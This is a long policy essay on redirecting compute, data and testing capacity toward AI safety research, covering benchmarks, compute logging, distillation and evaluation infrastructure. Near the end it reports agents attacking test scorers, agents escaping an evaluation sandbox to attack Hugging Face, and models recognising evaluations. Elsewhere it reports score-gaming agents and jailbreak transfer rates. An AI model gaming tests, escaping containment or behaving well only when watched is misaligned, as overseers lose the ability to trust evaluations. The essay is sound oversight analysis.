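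Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on safety research to move from having and testing ideas to designing the evaluations. That is largely work for people, and it is harder than it looks. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which covers three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes agents that raised a score while missing the point of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled code changes, which often misled the researchers who read them. More chips would produce more of this material for the same people to check.

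### Judging which safety research is worth doing

Much safety research has no metric for success, so someone has to judge whether a study of deception in today's models applies to future ones, or whether a proposed safeguard is worth a year's work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make such judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored them again. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

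Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so Fable 5's score is at the edge of what guessing would usually produce. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, which suggests that models do not acquire this kind of judgment just by becoming more capable.

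The gain from choosing well is easy to calculate. If one proposal is worth d more than the other and a judge picks the better one with probability p, the judge does better than a coin toss by

gain = (p − ½) × d

on average. At 77% the gain is 0.27d, and at 60% it is 0.10d, so a researcher's choice is worth 2.7 times as much as the best model's. At 50% it is zero, however many proposals the chips produce.

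The human figure is less reliable than it appears. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping the cases on which people were surest. Some of the gap between researchers and models may therefore come from choosing questions that suit researchers. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. But if experts struggle to agree on what good safety research is, developers will also find it hard to train models to recognise it.

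Models are much better at designing experiments once someone has given them a question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight research problems typical of frontier AI companies, with up to 40 hours on an H100 chip for each. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so the test measured only the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the best models, this ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

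For a safety team with a well-defined problem, that would be like having more than twice as many chips. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The clearest evidence that extra compute goes unused on unscored problems comes from agents that left much of their budget unspent. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton team that includes Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each agent had six days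 and $3,000 to spend on running models, but they spent only $1,130 and $1,235. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and they mostly responded to criticism from reviewing tools by adding caveats to their drafts.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents had money and time and were encouraged to use both, and they did not find a good use for them.

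More agents may also repeat the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Agents that share the same training tend to make the same errors, and when their work can't be scored, nobody may notice. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all have the same blind spot, it is still 20%. A company could therefore spend ten times as much on such studies and become far more confident without becoming any safer.

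The strongest argument for moving chips to safety research is that AI agents could take over the problems whose results can be scored, freeing people to work on the rest. Wen and colleagues say that they have far more promising directions than researchers, and that time spent on well-defined problems leaves less for vaguer ones. Handing the scored problems to agents would help a good deal at first. After that, progress would depend on how many people can do the unscored work, much as Tadepalli's ceiling depends on the share of tasks that AI cannot do.

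### Logging what the chips do

Moving chips to safety research is useful to a regulator only if someone can check that the chips are used for it. Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database covering every chip-hour it uses. For a research job, the entry would name the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. For a customer request, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text, whether the answer was later used in training, and the conversation itself, unless the company had promised the customer not to keep it.

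Entries in the log would link to one another, so if a coding agent launched a hundred experiments, an auditor could trace them all back to it. Without these links, a company could record the agent as ordinary internal use of a model when it was doing capability research.

The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, estimate how many chips were idle, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models to help with either.

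In one example of a company that is not pacing, capability research takes 64% of compute. Another 2% serves customers but produces conversations that the company trains on, so capability work totals 66%. Serving customers takes a further 19%, misuse classifiers 4% and other research 4%, and 7% is idle. Under pacing, capability work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%, which leaves 29% for everything else. If misuse classifiers and idle chips kept their combined 11%, other research could have 18%, more than four times its original share.

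The company would publish these shares every two weeks or so, with an account of its methods and likely errors. It would also describe perhaps 30 research projects that it had classed as non-capability work, picked at random in proportion to their compute. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrongly classed project is

1 − (1 − f)^30

where f is the share of non-capability research compute that is in the wrong category. If f is 10%, the chance is about 96%. If it is 2%, the chance is only 45%, although a cheat that small would gain little, and a company that repeated it every two weeks would probably have one of these projects in its published sample within a month or two. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description of it.

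An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen want companies to include them first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 law requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real penalties. They expect chief executives to check their own companies carefully before signing.

### Ways round the log

Dean and Larsen think this basic scheme would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade it. They mark seven points where a company could do this. They stress using compute outside the log, such as another firm's chips, and labeling capability work as something else. Executives might also lie, or employees might hide work from them. A company could also meet the target without lying by finding activities that improve its models but fall outside the definition.

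With further measures, they estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even against a determined company. The consequences for a regulator depend on what the 6% is measured against. If it is 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 20% for capability research could really be using 26%. In Gan's model, where the pace of research depends on the square root of compute, its research would advance about 14% faster than it should. If it is 6% of the reported share, the true share would be about 21%, and the research would advance only about 3% faster than it should.

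Under the first reading, the scheme could verify a large cut in capability research but not a small rise in safety research, because its error of six percentage points of compute is larger than the roughly 4% that Anthropic seems to spend on safety research. A rule that raised that share from 4% to 8% could go undetected, while a cut in capability research from 66% to 20% would be obvious.

### When safety work also makes models more able

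Anthropic's April experiment is hard to classify. It was meant to show how people could supervise models smarter than themselves, but its score measured how well a model could judge chat answers after training on poor labels. A company that solved that problem could train more capable models with less human effort, so the experiment would probably count as capability research under Dean and Larsen's definition. Most of the August experiments would be easier to defend as safety work, because their methods had to reduce a specific failure and only had to preserve general ability, not improve it.

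A regulator may therefore not know how much capability a given amount of safety research produces. Gan compares this uncertainty with uncertainty about how productive safety research is. The regulator in Gan's model must set fixed shares of compute before knowing either, and does so by *minimax regret*. It works out how far each rule could fall short of the best choice under full knowledge, and chooses the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest.

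Gan finds that fixing the shares of compute early does little harm if the productivity of safety research is the only uncertainty. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, the amount they can give up depends on the limit on lost services, which doesn't change if safety research turns out to be less useful. The regulator would get worse results than it expected, but would have chosen much the same shares had it known.

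Spillovers matter more because they change how much is lost by imposing a rule, and so which rules the regulator can accept. The effect is clearest under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, which put 25% of compute into safety research and leave 5% for capability research. The table applies Gan's square-root formula to these shares, starting from Gan's baseline lab and ignoring any spillover from that lab's original safety work.

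| Capability progress from an hour of safety research, compared with an hour of capability research | Effective capability share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15 months |
| A tenth | 7.5% | 12 months |
| A fifth | 10% | 10 months |
| Half | 17.5% | 6 months |
| The same | 30% | 3 months |

The AI Futures Project assumes a fifth. If a regulator will accept at most a 12-month delay because it fears a foreign rival, the same rule is too strict when there is no spillover and leaves time unused when the spillover is large. Learning that safety research is half as productive as expected would not change any of these dates.

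Safety research that speeds up capability also brings the next, more dangerous model sooner, which leaves less time to build up safety knowledge before it arrives. The research might still be worth doing, but its benefit is smaller than one would expect from its share of compute.

### Whether to count mixed work as safety

The main argument for Dean and Larsen's strict definition is that companies will classify work however suits them. If a company can count research as safety work because it has some safety benefit, it can relabel much of its work on training methods and report a slowdown that has not happened. Under the strict definition, a company can still study something like weak-to-strong supervision within its 20% for capability work.

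This work would then compete with research that improves the company's products more directly, and would probably lose. Safety teams would have a reason to choose projects that could not improve capability, even if other projects would reduce risk more. Methods for supervising very capable models, for example, are likely to be important for safety and commercially useful. A strict rule could give a safety team plenty of chips but let it use them only on its less important problems.

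The AI Futures Project's requirement to publish safety research partly addresses this problem. Companies can still do research that improves both safety and capabilities, but they lose much of the commercial advantage. The requirement does less to slow the industry as a whole, because a published method that makes one company's models more capable would help other companies' models too.

Other proposals don't require telling safety and capability work apart. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute for a company's internal research and development. Such a cap is much easier to check, but safety research would have to fit under it, and a company in a hurry might cut that research first. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, instead recommends that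 companies move resources away from the riskiest research once automated AI research passes a danger threshold. That would let useful work continue even if it also improves capability, but someone would have to judge which research is riskiest.

The strict definition seems right for a ceiling on capability research, where the danger is that companies hide progress. It suits a minimum for safety research less well, because it excludes some of the work that the minimum is meant to encourage. A regulator could count each hour of mixed work partly towards both. The AI Futures Project's assumption of a fifth does roughly this, but no one appears to have measured the right fraction. As a start, an auditor could build on Chen and colleagues' checks on general ability by applying a company's safety methods to a model and measuring how much more capable it becomes, though this would miss ideas that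 help only in the next generation of models.

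## Whether data can serve more than one project

A dataset can serve both safety and capability research in full, whereas an auditor may have to divide an hour of mixed research between the two. Copying a dataset also costs almost nothing. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens from a text collection of about 10.6 terabytes, which would fit on one hard drive, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The training run took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, which would cost between $0.9 million and $2.2 million at the chip price and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume. A second team could copy the text in about a day, but it would have to pay for the compute again.

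Developers nevertheless hold very different data, for legal, commercial and technical reasons.

### What keeps data in one place

A licence can allow one use of data and forbid another. AI companies let outside developers train on their models' answers to build products that don't compete with them, but object when rivals train on those answers, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Whether a company can use data can also depend on how it got the data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated copies of their books it had downloaded, although a judge had ruled that training on books it had bought was lawful.

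Companies also keep data secret because it is worth more when rivals don't have it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about technology in China, reports that leading developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which sellers often offer to more buyers at much lower prices some months later. The first buyer can still use the data then, but it has lost its lead over rivals.

If a company has promised customers not to keep their conversations, its safety team can't study misuse in them, however many chips it has. Some safety data is also too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, plans to share some tools only privately because of the information in them, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

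Finally, data may suit only one task or model. General text has many uses, and so does computer code. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that mixing code into the training text was worth as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language. The effect of model-generated data can depend much more on which model is trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, but generally only if both had started from the same base model. A company that trains its models on their predecessors' output could therefore pass on flaws that the same data would not give to another company's models.

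### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Law and consent can limit a data transfer that is technically easy, as the bankruptcy of Character.AI shows. The company, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its platform for sale, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors. Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale or at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

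Both sides could cite the company's privacy policy, which said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" but also allowed the company to disclose data when it sold its assets (Athrappully 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*). The attorneys general replied that a bankrupt company still has to obey state privacy law, and that federal law generally requires a parent's consent before a company discloses data about a child under 13. They also objected that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the company's promises or honour users' requests to delete their data.

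In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The opening offer had been $10 million. The buyer will receive user data, but not the accounts or data of people under 18. Based on registered ages, that excludes about a tenth of US accounts.

The company's technology was much easier to share. Disney agreed to pay up to $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to parts of it, including safety systems, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. Character.AI could therefore still sell the platform to someone else. Disney also agreed to hire at least 60 of the company's staff, who could not be shared in the same way.

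The chats that the attorneys general most wanted to protect would also be among the most useful for safety work. They include conversations in which children told chatbots about suicidal thoughts, and the company had assigned risk scores to users it flagged. The chats would help a developer build a system to detect similar conversations, but the children never agreed to that use.

### Using a larger model in place of data

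A developer that can't get more data can sometimes use more compute instead. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the best-known formula for this trade in 2022:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term is the loss from too small a model, and the third is the loss from too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from more than 400 training runs.

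Their estimates contained errors, partly because their fitting procedure stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from 240 of the original runs and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these give

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

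If the developer had half as much text, the last term would rise to 0.0969. To keep the loss the same, the middle term would have to fall to 0.0598, which takes a model 2.4 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so it would rise by only a fifth, but each answer would need 2.4 times as much compute.

| Training text | Model size for the same loss | Training compute | Compute per answer |
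|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 70 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 700 billion | about 170 billion | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 350 billion | about 1 trillion | 3.7 | 15 |
| 280 billion | about 3.4 trillion | 9.6 | 48 |
| below about 190 billion | no size is enough | | |

With the original 2022 constants, making up for a halving of the text would require a model 4.9 times as large and 2.5 times the compute. Below about 320 billion tokens, no model would be large enough.

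Relatively little extra compute can therefore replace the first half of the data, but no amount can replace the last seventh. An elasticity of substitution below 1 implies a limit of this kind. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) calculate that the formula's elasticity between model size and data is about 0.76, which makes them complements.

The real trade-off is probably worse than the table suggests. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of several sizes on limited text and found that the shortage harmed larger models more, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula also becomes less accurate beyond the scale of the runs used to fit it, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). The largest models in the 2022 runs had about 16 billion parameters,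 so applying the formula even to Chinchilla required extrapolation.

### Training on the same text again

Another way to use compute in place of data is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One model that saw 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the results as

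effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]

where U is the number of different tokens and r is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text by this formula, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5. No number of repeats is worth more than 16.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that too many repeats can make a model worse, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four to ten passes, depending on how many training tokens the model had per parameter. With 500 million different tokens, a model with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes reached the lowest loss. Using more compute, for either a larger model or more passes, raised the loss. Repeating one block of text several times before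 moving on to the next was also worse than spreading the repeats out.

That stopping point depends on the training method, which Chai and Xiong kept fixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) discouraged models from memorising their training text by penalising large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual. Loss then kept falling towards a limit as models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered that limit. Together, these methods could match the best result of ordinary training with 5.17 times less text.

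Xu and colleagues also trained the model on text with some words hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, beyond the gain from the stronger penalty, but it required an extra pass through the model for each batch.

According to Kim and colleagues, text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for this kind of training grows by about 300%. If developers divide extra compute equally between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the amount of text they need doubles each year. A 5.17-fold saving would then cover about two and a half years of growth. The saving might cover less, because most of these experiments used a few hundred million tokens and frontier models train on trillions.

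### Generated text and practice tasks

Developers can also use chips to generate new data, though this can degrade the models trained on it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained each of a series of models on the previous one's output, and the text eventually became nonsense. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models did not collapse if the generated text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Generated text can help even when it contains no new facts. Kim and colleagues trained a model to copy the predictions of another that had the same design and was trained on the same original text, and the second model had a lower loss than the first.

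Reinforcement learning uses *environments*, which are practice tasks with a program that scores each attempt. One example is faulty software with the tests that a repair has to pass. A model makes a different attempt each time, so a developer can get a lot of training data from one environment by running it many times.

A model stops learning from an environment when all its attempts get the same score, because it learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. If a model passes a task with probability p, the variance of its scores is p × (1 − p). That is 0.25 for a task it passes half the time and less than 0.05 for one it passes 95% of the time. An environment can therefore be nearly useless to the best model but still suit one a few months behind, which may partly explain why sellers can find later buyers at lower prices.

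### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", so the compute used to train the teacher helps produce data for the student. Kim and colleagues trained eight models with 300 million parameters each and distilled them into a single model of that size, which kept 83% of the gain from averaging all eight. Distillation removes most of the extra compute per answer that a larger model needs.

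Distillation can also give one company the benefit of another's compute. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that China's leading developers have about a sixteenth of the compute of their US counterparts, which should put them about 13 months behind. It estimates that unauthorised distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. If progress depends on the logarithm of compute, that gain is equivalent to having four times as many chips. The evidence behind the estimate is thin, and other estimates vary a good deal.

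The teacher model's owner uses very little computing power to supply the answers. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including AI developers training on Claude's answers. Paying customers accounted for 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year, so the customers who broke its terms probably used less than 2% of its compute, and they paid for that use.

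Companies have responded by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that the company's measures cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. But a customer who uses a model for programming still sees the code it writes and the actions it takes, and can test which code works.

Distillation trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, so it mostly helps companies that are behind. A slowdown at the leading companies would therefore slow their followers as well. Generating data also lets a company use compute now for later training, for example by producing the data before a pause.

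### Which safety data other developers can use

Developers have strong reasons to withhold data that makes their models more capable, and weaker reasons to withhold data about attacks on those models. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Six companies have taken part so far (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, for example to generate training data that fixes a known weakness in a model.

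By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures, but the forum gives no figures for how much they shared. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the forum to warn one another about distillation attempts. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies hold back some information because they aren't sure what competition law allows them to share.

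Jailbreaks and other red-team prompts (prompts that testers write to provoke harmful behaviour) are easy to share because anyone can enter them into any model, but the results may differ greatly between models. In 2023 Zou and colleagues developed attack text on small open models and then tried it on commercial ones. It succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only about 2% of the time against Claude. Recipients therefore still have to test shared prompts on their own models. In November 2026 the forum proposed a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much it lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This would help recipients decide which prompts to test first.

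Incident reports are also useful to other projects when the same cause could occur there. For example, any other company that runs its models on TPUs could use Anthropic's account of the bugs in its Claude servers to check for the same compiler fault.

Classifiers that detect harmful content are perhaps the easiest safety tools to reuse, because they read text and it matters little which model wrote it. Meta has published one, Llama Guard, that other developers can run alongside their own models. Many companies can use the same classifier at once, but each needs its own chips to check its own traffic.

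Records of one model's behaviour are much less useful to anyone else. If a developer has 10,000 transcripts showing how often its model deceives users, another company can learn little from them about how often its own model does. Tools for detecting deception in a model's internal calculations are even more specific, because another model arranges its calculations differently and researchers would have to retrain the tool. Methods are easier to reuse than records. Chen and colleagues' training methods also worked on larger models, though the researchers had to rerun the benchmarks on each one to learn this.

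## Whether safety-testing capacity can move between models, hazards and organisations

Rerunning an existing benchmark on a new model, as Chen and colleagues did, takes little more than compute. Other tests also need specialists, a laboratory or a sealed computer network, and any test of an unreleased model needs its owner's permission. Expanding safety testing therefore requires several things, some much easier to move than others.

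| What a test needs | Moves to another model | Moves to another hazard | Moves to another organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | yes | mostly | yes |
| Compute | yes | yes | yes, as money or cloud credits |
| Test tasks | until models have solved or seen them | rarely | yes, but each copy may leak |
| Test environments | if they can contain the new model | rarely | yes, with setup work |
| Human experts | yes | rarely | within limits set by contracts |
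| Access to the model | no | yes | only if the developer agrees |
| Trust | yes, within one company | partly | slowly, one organisation at a time |

### Software that every tester can use

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote a program called Inspect to run its own tests and published the code in May 2024. According to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, UK AISI still uses Inspect for many of its evaluations of frontier models.

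A test in UK AISI's *Inspect* consists of a set of tasks, a *solver* and a *scorer*. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. It may be a single question, or a loop in which the model runs commands on a computer and reads the results for hours. The scorer compares the answer with a correct one or has another model grade it. A tester can switch to a different company's model by changing one setting. Someone with a better way of getting good work from models can replace the solver and keep everything else. According to Inspect's documentation, other people can supply such extensions as separate packages.

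Several other testing organisations use Inspect at the same time, though British taxpayers paid for it only once. Hawk, METR's platform for running very large numbers of tests, supplies the infrastructure around Inspect, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR has published Hawk too, and its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions at least one government unit among Hawk's users. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, adopted Inspect in late 2024, and Epoch AI runs many of its benchmarks on it.

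New testers also need to know how to run thousands of long tests without errors, and they cannot learn this from code alone. UK AISI published its methods for this in June 2026.

### What a run costs, and what a task costs

Testers used to question models as if they were chatbots, as OpenAI points out in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Testing an agent that works for hours takes far more compute, but it still costs little compared with developing the agent. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 for each of the 21,730 runs.

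Runs have since become much longer. A complete attack on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps. The institute gave several models about ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. If a million tokens cost $1 on average, ten full-length attempts would cost about $1,000. A model allowed fewer tokens may get less far, so a tester with little money could mistake a dangerous model for a weak one.

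Extra compute makes such results more precise by allowing more attempts. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. With 80 attempts and the same proportion of successes, the range would be about 20% to 40%.

In December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The median cost per run for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which Anthropic spent on compute about every 0.3 seconds in the first half of 2026. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so attacking a real company could cost quite a different amount. But a government could run the test a hundred more times for about $17,000.

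A new network would cost more than that. UK AISI describes how security experts build these networks by hand, choosing the machines, the weaknesses and the order in which an attacker has to find them. None of that work helps with a test for biological weapons.

Tasks also become more expensive to make as models improve, because testers want to know how long each task takes a skilled person, and the tasks get longer. For METR's *HCAST* (2025), a set of 189 tasks, Rein, Becker and colleagues collected 563 human attempts, which took more than 1,500 hours and would cost about $150,000 at $100 an hour. METR reports that agents can now finish some software projects that would take people weeks. At the same hourly rate, three human attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 200 hours an attempt, would cost $3 million. In late 2025 METR (2025) was asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines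 of work.

### Novices at a laboratory bench

Some hazards cannot be tested with compute alone. A model that answers virology questions better than experts do may still give a beginner little help with laboratory work. Testing this requires giving beginners the model and access to a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory equipped for moderately dangerous microbes. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus of a kind common in gene therapy. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and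 had them choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

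Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence about a moderate one. A trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold.

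Moving chips to testing would hardly help with this. The participants were due to spend nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory. Even at $20 an hour, their time alone would cost about $480,000, enough for 2,800 runs of UK AISI's hardest network at the median price. The paper came out almost six months after the last session, by which time all three companies had released newer models. Repeating the study with those models would also require new participants, because people who have spent eight weeks growing cells are no longer novices.

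### How tests wear out

A test that models pass easily can no longer measure improvement. Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems written by leading mathematicians, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

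Saturation is a bigger problem in tests for danger, because the most useful result is often that the model fails. A developer can argue that a model is safe to release if it can't do the first steps of an attack. Once it can, the developer needs a harder test to show that the model would still fail at the complete attack, and harder tests usually cost more. Written biology tests became saturated in this way, which is part of why Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of the company's 22 short cybersecurity challenges at least once, but none of the hardest challenges on real systems. Those hardest challenges can still rule out some abilities, but they are also the most difficult to replace.

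Questions also leak. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that 93 programmers helped OpenAI to check in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a fraction c of the questions has leaked, and a model gets all of those right, then

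score = c + (1 − c) × p

where p is the model's true success rate. With a quarter of the questions leaked, a model that can really solve 40% scores 55%.

Unlike other datasets, secret test questions become less reliable with every copy. Testers who share tasks to help one another make those tasks unreliable sooner. They also reveal questions to a company whenever they put them to a model on the company's servers.

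A 2026 pilot dealt with that last problem. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of a Google model in which, according to Google DeepMind's staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. The evaluator was AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, launched in January 2026. If others can copy the arrangement, evaluators could use one secret set of prompts to test several companies' models.

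Secrecy doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% and people scored 92%. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the results don't show how it will behave with customers. The remedy is more realistic tests, which take longer to build.

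Agents also cheat on tests. METR's staff found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had attacked the scoring. Test environments can also become too weak to contain agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

### Who does the testing

A few organisations do much of the outside testing of frontier models. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, asked OpenAI who had tested its models, OpenAI named the US and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular).

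METR has grown quickly, raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. It takes no funding from AI companies and turns down donations that their employees make or direct. However, METR discloses that it uses a large number of free tokens from the developers, so its work would become more expensive if a company stopped supplying them.

The British institute began with £100 million of public money in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Small teams can still find serious problems. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, in 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT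 Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, believes the European Union's AI Office has the power to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity. It has recommended grants of $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI and $200,000 to another group, Apart Research, to test whether models manipulate people. The AI Office also pays METR for technical help. The same few experts therefore advise the regulator and test the companies it regulates.

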